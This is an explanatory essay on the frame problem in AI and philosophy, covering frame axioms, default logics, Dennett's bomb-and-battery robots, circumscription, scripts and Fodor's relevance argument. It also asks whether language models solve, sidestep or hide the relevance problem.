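# The frame problem of relevance, and whether language models sidestep it

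## From a problem in logic to a problem about relevance

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind, concerns how a reasoner can keep up with a changing world without going back over everything it knows. The name refers to two different problems. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) posed the original, technical frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. It is the problem of how a programmer working in formal logic can state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The philosophers Daniel Dennett, in 1978, and Jerry Fodor, in 1983, then used the name for a wider problem, the relevance problem. This is the problem of how a person who knows a great deal usually manages to use the few facts that bear on a situation without first examining the countless facts that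 do not.

Logicians have largely dealt with the technical problem, but philosophers still disagree about relevance. The question of relevance now also arises about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they handle a good deal of everyday common sense even though nobody gave them rules about what is relevant to what.

### The technical problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will reach its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up someone's number in the phone book and dials it, and the program should be able to prove that the two will then be in conversation. The proof failed because the premises didn't guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number.

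The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler case, with two rules about the effects of actions:

- After someone paints object x in color c, x has color c.
- After someone moves object x to place p, x is at p.

Suppose that object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue object in the garden, but all that follows from the two rules is that A is in the garden. Neither rule covers what moving does to color, so it remains logically possible that A turned some other color on the way out of the door. The obvious repair is to add statements about what does not happen, which logicians call frame axioms:

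- If x had color c before a move, x has color c after it.
- If x was at place p before someone painted it, x is at p afterwards.

With two actions and two properties, this requires two extra lines. The number of extra lines grows with the product of actions and properties, since most actions leave most properties unchanged and each such pair needs its own axiom. A description of ordinary life could easily include 100 actions and 500 properties, which makes 50,000 pairs. If each action changes three properties, 300 of the pairs are real effects and the other 49,700 need frame axioms. Each property the programmer adds later requires nearly a hundred more.

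McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, thought it unreasonable and even infeasible to write all this out for a general store of common sense. He also took human performance as evidence that it must be unnecessary. People are not aware of knowing thousands of facts about what actions leave alone, and they do not recite such facts when they tell someone what an action does. (The word "frame" came from the coordinate frames of geometry. McCarthy wondered whether "persistence problem" would have been a better name.)

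People seem to rely on a single default, the common-sense law of inertia, by which an action is assumed to leave a fact unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. This "unless" is hard to express in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the programmer has written that moved objects keep their color, and then thinks of moving an object into a pot of paint. Adding this case contradicts the old axiom instead of correcting it. The programmer could write the exception into the axiom, but then the program would have to establish that no pot of paint is involved before it could conclude anything about color, and the same goes for each further exception. McCarthy and Hayes noted that a phone call can fail because the page is missing from the book, the caller is blind, someone has inked out the number, or the phone company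 printed it wrongly, and that they could think of as many more difficulties as they wished.

Non-monotonic logics drop the restriction, so that a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), follows the fortunes of a rule that the logician Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. For a moment 0 before an action and a moment 1 after it, the rule comes to this:

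$$\frac{R_0(x) \; : \; M\,R_1(x)}{R_1(x)}$$

If x has property R before the action, and we can consistently assume that x still has R afterwards, then we can conclude that it does. The letter M marks the assumption, which doesn't have to be proved as long as it contradicts nothing. Five hundred rules like this, one for each property, replace the 49,700 frame axioms. If we add a rule about pots of paint, the default conclusion about color no longer follows wherever the new rule applies.

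Getting such defaults to yield the right answers was harder than it looked. In McCarthy's own version, the program assumed as few abnormal changes as it could. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gave a counterexample, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The man should die, and his death counts as one abnormal change. But there is also only one abnormal change if the gun somehow comes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. The program's rule therefore allows both histories, and it cannot conclude that the man is dead. Hanks and McDermott took this to show that the logics they had examined were inherently unable to represent such reasoning.

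That was too pessimistic. As Lifschitz points out, they had not tried Reiter's own rule. It gives the right answer here if the programmer writes each effect as a one-way rule, so that the program can infer a death from a shot with a loaded gun but can't infer an empty gun from the man's survival. By 2001 engineers had used a version of Reiter's rule in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver after several parts of its control system had failed. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, chance effects and continuous change, and researchers still refine the methods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

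All of these methods start from a list of actions and properties that somebody has already drawn up. The Shuttle's programmers had decided which switches and wires to include in the description, so the program did not have to work out what was relevant.

### The tea-cup robot

A robot making tea might have no such help, or much less of it, and might store its knowledge as many separate, sentence-like statements: where the cup is, how warm the room is, what the date is, what color the teapot is, how its own arms are bent. When it takes the cup from the cupboard, the statement about the cup's location becomes false and needs revision. The statements about the temperature and the teapot are still true. But if a spoon was lying in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot's record of where the spoon is will be wrong.

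A robot with a few dozen statements can check each one to find those that need revising, but with anything like a human being's knowledge it would have to search an enormous store every time it turned a motor. Most AI programs of the period avoided this with what Drew McDermott, who helped devise the Yale shooting problem, called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates only the facts that the action is known to change, here the cup's location and the contents of the cupboard, and lets the rest lie. This takes little computation, but the robot's records still place the spoon in the cupboard. The strategy also gives the robot no way to tell when its revisions are complete, which it would have to know before it could safely assume that everything else had stayed the same.

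Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. When the robot takes out the cup, the important consequence is that it can now fill the cup from the pot if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard, even though the action and the stored facts are the same. A programmer can write down what matters for each of these tasks, but people cope with an open-ended range of situations, and Fodor argued that no fact can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant to any of them.

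The relevance problem has an epistemological form and a computational one. The epistemological problem is what makes a fact relevant to a situation, and how a store of statements could capture this when relevance depends so heavily on context. The computational problem is how a reasoning process can reach the relevant facts without searching through the others. More efficient search can leave the epistemological problem unsolved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a search engine given "banana" and "mandolin" finds the pages that mention both among several billion in a fraction of a second, but its speed doesn't explain how a thinker could work out that those were the words to look up. Conversely, a robot with a perfect test of relevance would still face the computational problem if it had to apply the test to every statement it stored, because it would take too long to act.

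Philosophers posed the problem for machines that store explicit statements and draw inferences from them, because AI researchers of the time built machines that way and many philosophers thought minds worked that way too. Language models are instead networks of simple connected units, with no list of statements inside them, and there was already disagreement in the 1990s about whether the problem also arises for such networks.

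### Language models and behavior guidance

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how it learns. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the network estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it:

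$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Given "To be or not to", a trained network should put most of the probability on "be". An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the estimate is poor. This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

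Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called posttraining, turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies and adjust it toward answers that people rank highly. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the tendencies that led to good ones. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

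Nobody writes a frame axiom at any stage. If a model gives the right answer about the blue object in the garden, it does so because of regularities in text that training has left in its weights. The model may still do more than parrot text. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what the trained system does, and posttraining adds other objectives.

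The model works from its weights and from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. As the model processes each token, an operation called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the result. A relevant fact, such as the one about the tea-cup robot's spoon, may be in the window, or it may be something the model learned in training that nobody in the conversation has mentioned.

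Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A model with written reasoning went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans. Writing the candidates down let the model compare them against the clues, but the model still had to generate coffee beans as a candidate first.

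Developers want to influence how models act in situations that they cannot list in advance, and some of them write behavior guidance, a document that sets out how the model should act. The main example is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic describes as a detailed account of the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, but warns that the model's actual behavior may fall short of it. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles toward explaining the reasons behind them. A company spokesperson said that models need to generalize from broad principles to show good judgment in novel situations. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, likewise observed that the document sets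 out high-level values without dictating the exact course of action.

Guidance of this kind depends on the model being able, in practice, to tell what is relevant. With a broad principle, unlike a rule that lists its own conditions, the model has to notice which features of a case make the principle apply. People who write such guidance cannot list every circumstance that might matter, just as McCarthy and Hayes could not for their phone call, so they rely on the model to fill in what they left out.

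### Solved, sidestepped or hidden

One possible verdict is that language models have solved the relevance problem, meaning that they have a method for finding what is relevant. Good answers on familiar cases are weak evidence of this, since the same case may have appeared many times in a model's training text with the relevant fact already pointed out. Stronger evidence would be that, in situations absent from its training text, the model used a fact when it mattered and ignored it when it did not.

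A system sidesteps the problem if its design keeps the question from arising. One precedent is the robots Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s and 1990s, which reacted directly to their surroundings and had no store of statements to keep up to date. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, objected that such machines "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what those features meant. A similar argument for language models is that, without a list of stored statements to search, they don't have to choose which ones to examine. Dreyfus's objection raises the further question of whether a model can still respond when the significance of a fact changes with the context.

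The problem is hidden if the system does choose what to treat as relevant but nobody can inspect the choice. Written reasoning might help by showing some of the considerations, though how much is uncertain. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logical validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct.

A system can solve the problem of relevance with a method that works well but can't be inspected, so the problem can be both solved and hidden. It can't be both sidestepped and hidden on the same task, because sidestepping it means making no choice about what is relevant, and a hidden choice is still a choice. The hidden case is the difficult one for people who write behavior guidance. They can read what the model did and any reasons it wrote down, but if it overlooked a fact that should have changed its answer, the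 omission may not show in either.

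## Dennett's robots and knowledge that must be found in time

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduced the relevance problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 works out that an action called PULLOUT (Wagon, Room) will bring the battery out, and it performs the action before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact stored, but it never draws the equally simple conclusion that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

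The tea-cup robot made the same mistake with the spoon. Dennett traced the mistake to an assumption, made in a planning system from 1971, that an action changes only what its definition lists. The programmer can patch the definition, but doing so creates other problems.

The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces an action's side effects as well as its intended effects. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions are all true, but an action has endlessly many true consequences, and R1D1's method does not prioritize the one about the bomb. Shakey, a real robot of the period, could feasibly go through all its frame axioms only because its surroundings had so few features.

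R2D1, the last of the three, tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it puts each one on a list of things to ignore as soon as it finds it irrelevant. Then the bomb goes off. Nothing in the story suggests that R2D1 tagged anything wrongly, but it had to derive each implication before tagging it, so the tagging only added to the work that had already made R1D1 too slow.

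Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why more logic doesn't help here. Classical logic is monotonic, so a system with added axioms about relevance still produces all the unwanted theorems, along with new ones stating that they are irrelevant. To reach the battery in time, a robot has to ignore most of its knowledge, and it has to ignore the right part without looking through it first.

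### What a midnight snack requires

People manage this all the time. Dennett's example is making a late-night sandwich. He suspects there is turkey, mayonnaise and beer in the refrigerator and bread in the breadbox, makes a plan, and carries it out. The plan depends on facts that nobody would think to mention. Beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. A hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread mayonnaise with the knife. Friction will keep the bread on the plate during the walk to the armchair.

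None of this goes through the man's mind, but Dennett argued that he still uses it, because he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. The *Sphex* wasp, by contrast, repeats the same check of its burrow until it drops. Behavior that varies with so many facts must draw on information about them somehow, or its success would be luck or magic. This doesn't mean that the brain tests the facts one by one, and Dennett thought it had better not. He also admitted that conscious deliberation was the only model anyone had of how information gets used, and he left open whether a well-integrated set of routines might be enough for the more mindless tasks.

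In Dennett's view, philosophers had missed the problem because they described thinking in terms of what ideas mean. David Hume, for instance, explained learning by habits of association. On this account, a child who gets spanked for taking cookies comes to connect cookies with spanking and spanking with pain, and so leaves the jar alone. Dennett asks why the idea of pain should make the child hold back instead of reciting poetry or turning a pirouette. Holding back makes sense given what pain means, but saying so doesn't describe a mechanism that would produce it. He compares this to explaining a stage trick by saying that the magician doesn't really saw the lady in half but only makes it look that way.

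An AI programmer can't stop there, because the computer starts out with no information about the world. The programmer has to give it all the information it needs to plan in a changing world, in a form it can use. Dennett calls this the installation problem. The semantic half of the problem is which information to install, such as the facts about the beer and the jar. The syntactic half is what format, structure or mechanism should hold that information.

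A long list of sentences is a poor answer to the syntactic half. Dennett reckons that people know trillions of things, including that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the refrigerator doesn't cause a nuclear holocaust in the kitchen. The designer also can't install a few axioms and leave the agent to deduce the rest, because many facts about the world don't follow from one another. Space is limited, but time matters more. Dennett would not call a creature intelligent if it could solve any problem but needed a million years to do it.

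In 1984 a research company in Texas took on the semantic half by brute force, starting Cyc, a database of common sense that staff entered by hand. Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), described it as an attempt to build the proverbial walking encyclopedia, which should be able to work out, for instance, that sunbathers are rare on Cape Cod in February. According to Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, the plan was for about 100 million entries, with as many as 30 people typing at once, but after six years they had entered only a little over one million. At that pace the job would have taken nearly 600 years. Even a finished Cyc would have needed a way to find the right entries in time. Dennett wrote in *Cognitive Wheels* that a walking encyclopedia not designed to do this "will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge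 of cliffs". A robot approaching a cliff has to retrieve and combine what it knows about cliffs, gravity and damage before it gets to the edge.

McCarthy thought this metaphor left something out. In his notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he pointed out that an encyclopedia with only knowledge wouldn't even walk. It also needs a mechanism that reasons from the knowledge to a conclusion about what to do, and then does it. This addition makes Dennett's point more precise without weakening it. McCarthy had proposed such a program in 1958, but he conceded that none existed yet and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood.

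McCarthy also complained about the name, wanting to keep "frame problem" for the technical problem and find another term for Dennett's. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports similar protests from McDermott and Hayes, who saw no connection between the philosophers' worries and the original problem. They had a point about the history, but Lormand adds that the philosophers' challenges still need an answer if human thinking is a kind of computation.

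### Why perfect probabilities would not be enough

To make a sandwich or rescue a battery, an agent needs good expectations about what will happen, so some people have concluded that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction, the problem of what past experience entitles us to believe about the future. The philosopher James Fetzer took this view in 1991. Hayes rejected it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it highly controversial.

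Dennett had already argued against it by supposing that induction was solved. Imagine that R1D1 has perfect knowledge of the probability of every effect of its actions that it could detect. Among its beliefs about pulling out the wagon are these:

- The wheels will make an audible noise (probability 0.7864).
- The door will open inward and not outward (0.5).
- There will be no live elephants in the room (0.999996).
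- The bomb will stay on the wagon (0.997).

R1D1 believes exactly what it should, but it still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others. Sorting the beliefs by probability doesn't help, because the one about elephants would rank higher. Weighting each outcome by how much it matters to the robot is better, since it would put the bomb at the top, but only after the robot had also worked out weights for the wheels, the door and the elephants. The robot would be repeating R2D1's mistake, using numbers instead of tags.

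The argument shows that solving induction wouldn't be enough. Induction could still be part of a solution, because an agent could learn from experience which kinds of fact tend to matter. Those lessons would have to change how the agent retrieves what it knows, because if it stored them as further beliefs, it would have to find them in time as well.

### The bridge and the missing oars

R1 overlooked an effect of its action. An agent can also overlook a condition that an action needs in order to work. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. The list of conditions has no end, as with McCarthy and Hayes's phone call.

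McCarthy illustrated it with a puzzle that AI researchers often used. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries will be eaten. The standard solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When he hears that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. Once bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, and after that a winged horse. When he is told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

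As a matter of logic he is right every time, because the text of the puzzle excludes none of these things. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people don't need one. He proposed instead a rule called circumscription, by which a program assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given what the program knows:

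$$\big[A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

Let P be the property of preventing the use of the boat, and let Φ be any property. If everything the program knows about P would still hold with Φ in place of P, and everything that has Φ also has P, then the program may conclude that everything with P has Φ. Suppose it knows only that a certain leak prevents the use of the boat, and let Φ be the property of being that leak. Both conditions hold, so the program concludes that the leak is the only obstacle. If it then learns that the oars are missing too, what it knows about P no longer holds with Φ in place of P, so it can no longer draw that conclusion.

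McCarthy pointed out that solvers can treat the result as settled in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned counts, but someone at a real river would treat it as a hypothesis and perhaps look for a bridge. He also wrote that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription therefore determines what to conclude from the relevant facts, but they still have to be collected first.

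Some people suggested that the program could treat a bridge as improbable. McCarthy answered that we think of the normal case first and usually don't consider bridges or sea monsters at all, let alone how likely they are. This fits Dennett's argument about R1D1, since in both cases the difficulty arises before any probabilities are assigned.

In everyday speech we deal with the open list of exceptions by saying "other things being equal", as in "a rowboat will get two people across a river, other things being equal". Dennett points out that the phrase is useful only because nobody has to say which other things, or what would count as their being equal. A speaker who could answer those questions could give the full list of conditions and drop the phrase. Instead, people rely on recognizing an exception when one turns up. Dennett suggests that one way to see the frame problem is as the attempt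 to get a computer to reason like this, ignoring what it should ignore while still recognizing the occasional fact that upsets the plan.

### Frames and scripts

Two well-known proposals tried to use stereotypes to find relevant knowledge in time. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed storing knowledge in "frames" (unrelated to frame axioms). A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the details. Each slot normally has a default value, which the program keeps until it learns otherwise. Roger Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), proposed scripts, which set out the usual order of events. His restaurant script has scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. If a story says that John went into a restaurant and found his hamburger tasteless, the program can infer that he sat down. The word "restaurant"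 normally calls up the script, but it shouldn't in a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant.

A program with enough frames and scripts would attend to the right things in familiar surroundings because its designer had built in those habits. Dennett saw this as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems the program was likely to meet. The program does well as long as the world matches the stereotype or a variation the designer expected. Otherwise, it misreads the situation and usually can't recover, much like an insect whose fixed routine has gone wrong. The designer can add a provision for that case, but the program has learned nothing and will need the designer again. People use stereotypes too, but they made their own, and they have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

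Minsky and Schank had thought about unexpected cases. Minsky's frames could include instructions for when an expectation failed, and a retrieval network was supposed to supply a better frame if the first one didn't fit. Schank gave the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. No script covers this, but readers understand it from their general knowledge of how people pursue power. Schank and Abelson, in *Plans* (1977), accepted that nobody could write a script for every story, and assumed that people handle new situations with the more general mechanisms that underlie scripts. But somebody also had to write the general plans and the instructions for failure. Minsky acknowledged that he often proposed a way of storing knowledge without specifying the processes that would use it.

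Dennett also complained that nobody had explained how experience could guide people in writing their own scripts. Schank (1980) had partly explained this in *Language and Memory*. Psychologists had found that people mix up stories about visits to the dentist and the doctor. This would be odd if each kind of visit had its own complete script in memory, so Schank concluded that people assemble scripts when they need them, from smaller pieces that many situations share. People also remember exceptions, so someone who has eaten at Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant where customers paid before they ate, will think of it when they find another restaurant like that, and can use the earlier visit to predict what comes next.

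But the reminder may bring back the whole evening, including an argument at the table that had nothing to do with when people paid. Schank said that separating the experiences that help with prediction from those that don't is one of the most formidable tasks in understanding, and he left how people learn to do it as a big question for the future. His theory explains where scripts come from better than earlier theories did, but it still depends on a sense of relevance.

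### Cognitive wheels and four tests

Even if somebody built a robot that always rescued its battery, we might learn nothing from it about how people get their snacks. Dennett calls a design in the theory of mind a cognitive wheel if it is profoundly unbiological, however elegant it may be as technology. The name refers to the fact that wheels are an excellent way of moving about, yet no reptile, bird or mammal has them, probably because it would be so hard to get blood and nerve signals across a turning joint.

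Dennett admitted that the idea was vague, and he didn't mean it as a general case against AI. Any computer model will differ from a brain in its smallest details, but it can still explain something about people if its parts correspond to real mental processes at some level between those details and observable behavior. Dennett suspected that none of the existing proposals about the frame problem had parts that corresponded at any such level. Without that correspondence, we learn from circumscription only that people jump to conclusions and ignore things, which we already knew. But he allowed that work like McCarthy's might clarify what any solution has to achieve, in a brain or a machine.

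Whether a system uses the right knowledge in time is a separate question from whether it does so the way people do. A cognitive wheel could use the right knowledge in time while working differently from a person. Dennett had no solution, but his examples imply four tests of whether a system uses the right knowledge in time, and they apply to a language model as much as to a wagon-pulling robot.

The system has to be fast enough for its conclusions to be useful, which R1D1 and R2D1 were not. It also has to respond to changed facts, so that it drops the plan for a turkey sandwich when the turkey is poisoned. Each requirement is much easier to meet without the other. R1 was quick because it considered so little, and R1D1 might have considered the bomb if it had had more time. We can't expect the system to be perfect, since people also overlook obvious things, such as whether a piano they are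 carrying upstairs will fit round the corner. Dennett thought we stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking our progress as we go.

Checking progress helps only if the system can be surprised. Dennett wanted a snack-making robot to be surprised by mayonnaise as hard as concrete or a beer glass glued to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected soft mayonnaise and a glass it could lift, so it must already have been using what it knows about mayonnaise and glasses, even though nobody had mentioned either.

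The remaining test is whether the robot can recover, without its designers rewriting it, when a situation falls outside the cases they had in mind. McCarthy's notes distinguish redesigning a robot from telling it a fact, which a person can do without understanding much about how the robot works. Most programs of the time did badly even when told facts. A program that had drawn only true conclusions could start drawing false ones after someone told it something true.

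## Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant

Dennett left open how far engineers might get with the relevance problem. Fodor was more pessimistic, even though he had done as much as anyone to establish the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head. He came to believe, in large part because of the relevance problem, that the theory suits perception and language but fails for most of what people ordinarily call thinking.

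In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) distinguished specialized systems, or modules, from the central systems that decide what to believe and do. A module deals with one kind of subject matter, such as speech or visual input, and its structure is mostly innate. Perhaps its most important feature is informational encapsulation, meaning it can use only a small, fixed stock of information, whatever else the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal, because the visual system has no access to that belief.

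Encapsulation prevents vision from using the rest of what a person knows, but it also spares vision the relevance problem. Chow (2013) points out that an encapsulated system has little information to search, and that only this information could count as relevant. The visual system never has to work out whether a football score bears on the length of a line, because it has no access to the score. Someone wondering whether there is any beer in a friend's fridge does have access to the score, and it might be relevant.

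Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the fixing of belief, and suspected that this was because central systems are not modular. His argument, which he developed in the 1983 book, an essay of 1987 and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), comes to this:

1. Deciding what to believe is isotropic (any belief may turn out to bear on any other) and Quinean (it depends on properties of the whole belief system).
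2. Classical computation responds only to local, formal properties of symbols.
3. Relevance and simplicity are not local properties of symbols.
4. So classical computation cannot explain central thought.

### Whether everyday thought resembles science

Fodor supported the claim about belief with an analogy to science, where reasoning is public. Scientific reasoning is isotropic, meaning that evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. The way objects fall on Earth is relevant to the way planets move, although nobody knew this until Newton. Analogy is the extreme case, because it draws on seemingly unrelated subjects. Physicists have modeled electric current on flowing water and the atom on the solar system. A list of relevant facts drawn up beforehand would have left out the ones that helped.

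The beer example works the same way on a smaller scale. As Chow tells it, the football score looks irrelevant until we add that the friend's favorite team was playing and that he usually drinks too much when it wins. Given those background beliefs, the score is evidence about the beer in the fridge. With odd enough background beliefs, even an itchy hand could be evidence about a promotion.

"Quinean" refers to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence bears on our beliefs as a whole, not one at a time. When two theories fit the same measurements equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simpler one, or the one that lets them keep more of what they already believe. Neither preference depends on any single fact. Likewise, we believe a neighbor who says that her cat caught a mouse, but we doubt her if she says that it walked through a wall, because believing her would mean giving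 up many other beliefs. How many we would have to give up depends on the rest of what we believe.

Isotropy concerns where a relevant fact might come from, whereas a Quinean property, such as simplicity, belongs to the system as a whole. A thinker could have every relevant fact and still have to judge which theory was simplest.

Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels denied that Fodor's analogy between everyday thought and science was useful. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends the analogy against them, but concludes that everyday thought resembles science in a somewhat different way than Fodor described. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, object that we should not measure human intelligence against ideal rationality.

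The most obvious difference between science and everyday thought is that science is slow. It takes teams of people many years, and even then they miss things. Isotropy need only mean that no belief is off limits, and that people sometimes notice a connection between matters they had always kept apart. This seems true of everyday thought, and it is enough to show that central systems are not encapsulated. It doesn't show that people consult every belief before reaching a conclusion, though Fodor sometimes wrote as if it did. Scientists don't do that, and people making everyday judgments even more obviously don't.

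### What a symbol contributes to a plan

A classical computer manipulates symbols according to their form. Given "it is cold and it is windy", it can derive "it is cold" by a rule that copies whatever stands to the left of "and", regardless of what the words mean. The main attraction of the computational theory of mind was that it showed how a physical mechanism could get from true premises to true conclusions by following such rules.

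It matters for Fodor's argument that the form of a symbol stays the same wherever the symbol occurs. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, explain why the theory needs this. If the form of "no wind tomorrow" changed with every plan it entered, a psychologist could not say in general what that thought does to people's plans, because there would be no single symbol to generalize about. Fodor considered a looser theory, in which a symbol's role could depend on its formal relations to other symbols, but he held that this would no longer be classical computation. (Attention in a language model, which lets surrounding tokens change how the model processes each one, at least resembles such a departure.)

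In 2000, Fodor gave the example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. Because the same symbol adds different amounts of complexity to the two plans, he concluded that complexity can't depend on the form of the symbol.

We can write the argument out. Let $C(T)$ be the complexity of a plan $T$. The complexity that a belief $b$ adds to the plan is

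$$\Delta(b, T) = C(T + b) - C(T)$$

The belief about the wind adds a lot of complexity to the sailing plan and none to the driving plan. Fodor's crucial step is that if a belief affected a plan's complexity only through the belief's own form, which never changes, it would have to add the same amount of complexity to every plan.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that this confuses what a belief contributes with the result of contributing it. If $s$ stands for form, the added complexity could be

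$$\Delta(b, T) = f\big(s(b),\, s(T)\big)$$

Here $s(b)$ stays constant, but Δ varies because it also depends on the form of the plan. Such cases are common in nature. For example, a gram of matter has the same mass wherever it is added, but it will hardly change the size of the Moon and could enormously change the size of a star on the brink of collapse.

Fodor himself had drawn this distinction between what something contributes and the result of adding it. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text makes an even word count odd and an odd one even. Fodor agreed that the sentence contributes the same three words each time and that only the result depends on the context. He denied that simplicity works this way, because a thought does not add the same degree of complexity to every theory. But the degree of complexity it adds is the result, so his answer assumes the point in dispute.

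Perhaps Fodor was assuming that a belief has its own simplicity, of the same kind a plan has, and that the two add up. Ludwig and Schneider test this with shapes, counting a shape as simpler the fewer sides it has. Three equal squares arranged in an L make a shape with six sides. Adding a fourth square in the notch makes one big square with four sides, so the shape becomes simpler. Adding another small square on top of the big one, flush with a corner, makes a shape with six sides again. Both added squares have four sides, but the first made the whole simpler and the second made it more complex.

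The objection defeats Fodor's proof, but it does not establish that the mind is a classical computer, which Ludwig and Schneider treat as an empirical question. They think the classical picture is more plausible on this point, because scientists keep finding ways to explain facts about wholes by the intrinsic properties of the parts and how the parts combine. For example, Kepler's laws apply to planets, and being a planet depends on a certain relation to a star, but more basic laws that don't refer to planets explain Kepler's laws.

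The relevance problem remains even so. The formula allows the result to depend on the form of the whole plan or belief system, and a computer that works on a few symbols at a time still needs a way to take all of that form into account. Fodor said in 2000 that going through everything is the "only guaranteed way" for a classical computer to work out a global property. This is a claim about how much computation is needed, not a proof that classical computers can't respond to relevance, so it leaves room to look for more efficient methods.

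The cost of the exhaustive method is certainly prohibitive. Testing beliefs one at a time would not be enough, because the football score bears on the beer only in combination with the belief about the friend's favorite team and the belief about his drinking. Even for a thinker with just 1,000 beliefs, the number of possible groups of three is

$$\binom{1000}{3} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

and Dennett put the number of things people know in the trillions.

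### Hamlet's problem and sleeping dogs

In the 1987 essay Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A module can stop once it has gone through its own stock of information, but an isotropic thinker has no such stopping point, because the next belief it considers might always overturn the conclusion. Dennett's robot R2D1 was still sorting relevant implications from irrelevant ones when the bomb went off.

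McDermott's sleeping-dog strategy is one way to stop searching for consequences, though it will sometimes miss one that matters, as the tea-cup robot missed the spoon. McDermott's defense was that people miss things too. A chess novice can know the rules and the position on the board and still lose a queen to a move that follows from them. If people are fallible in this way, it seems unfair to demand that a program find every consequence.

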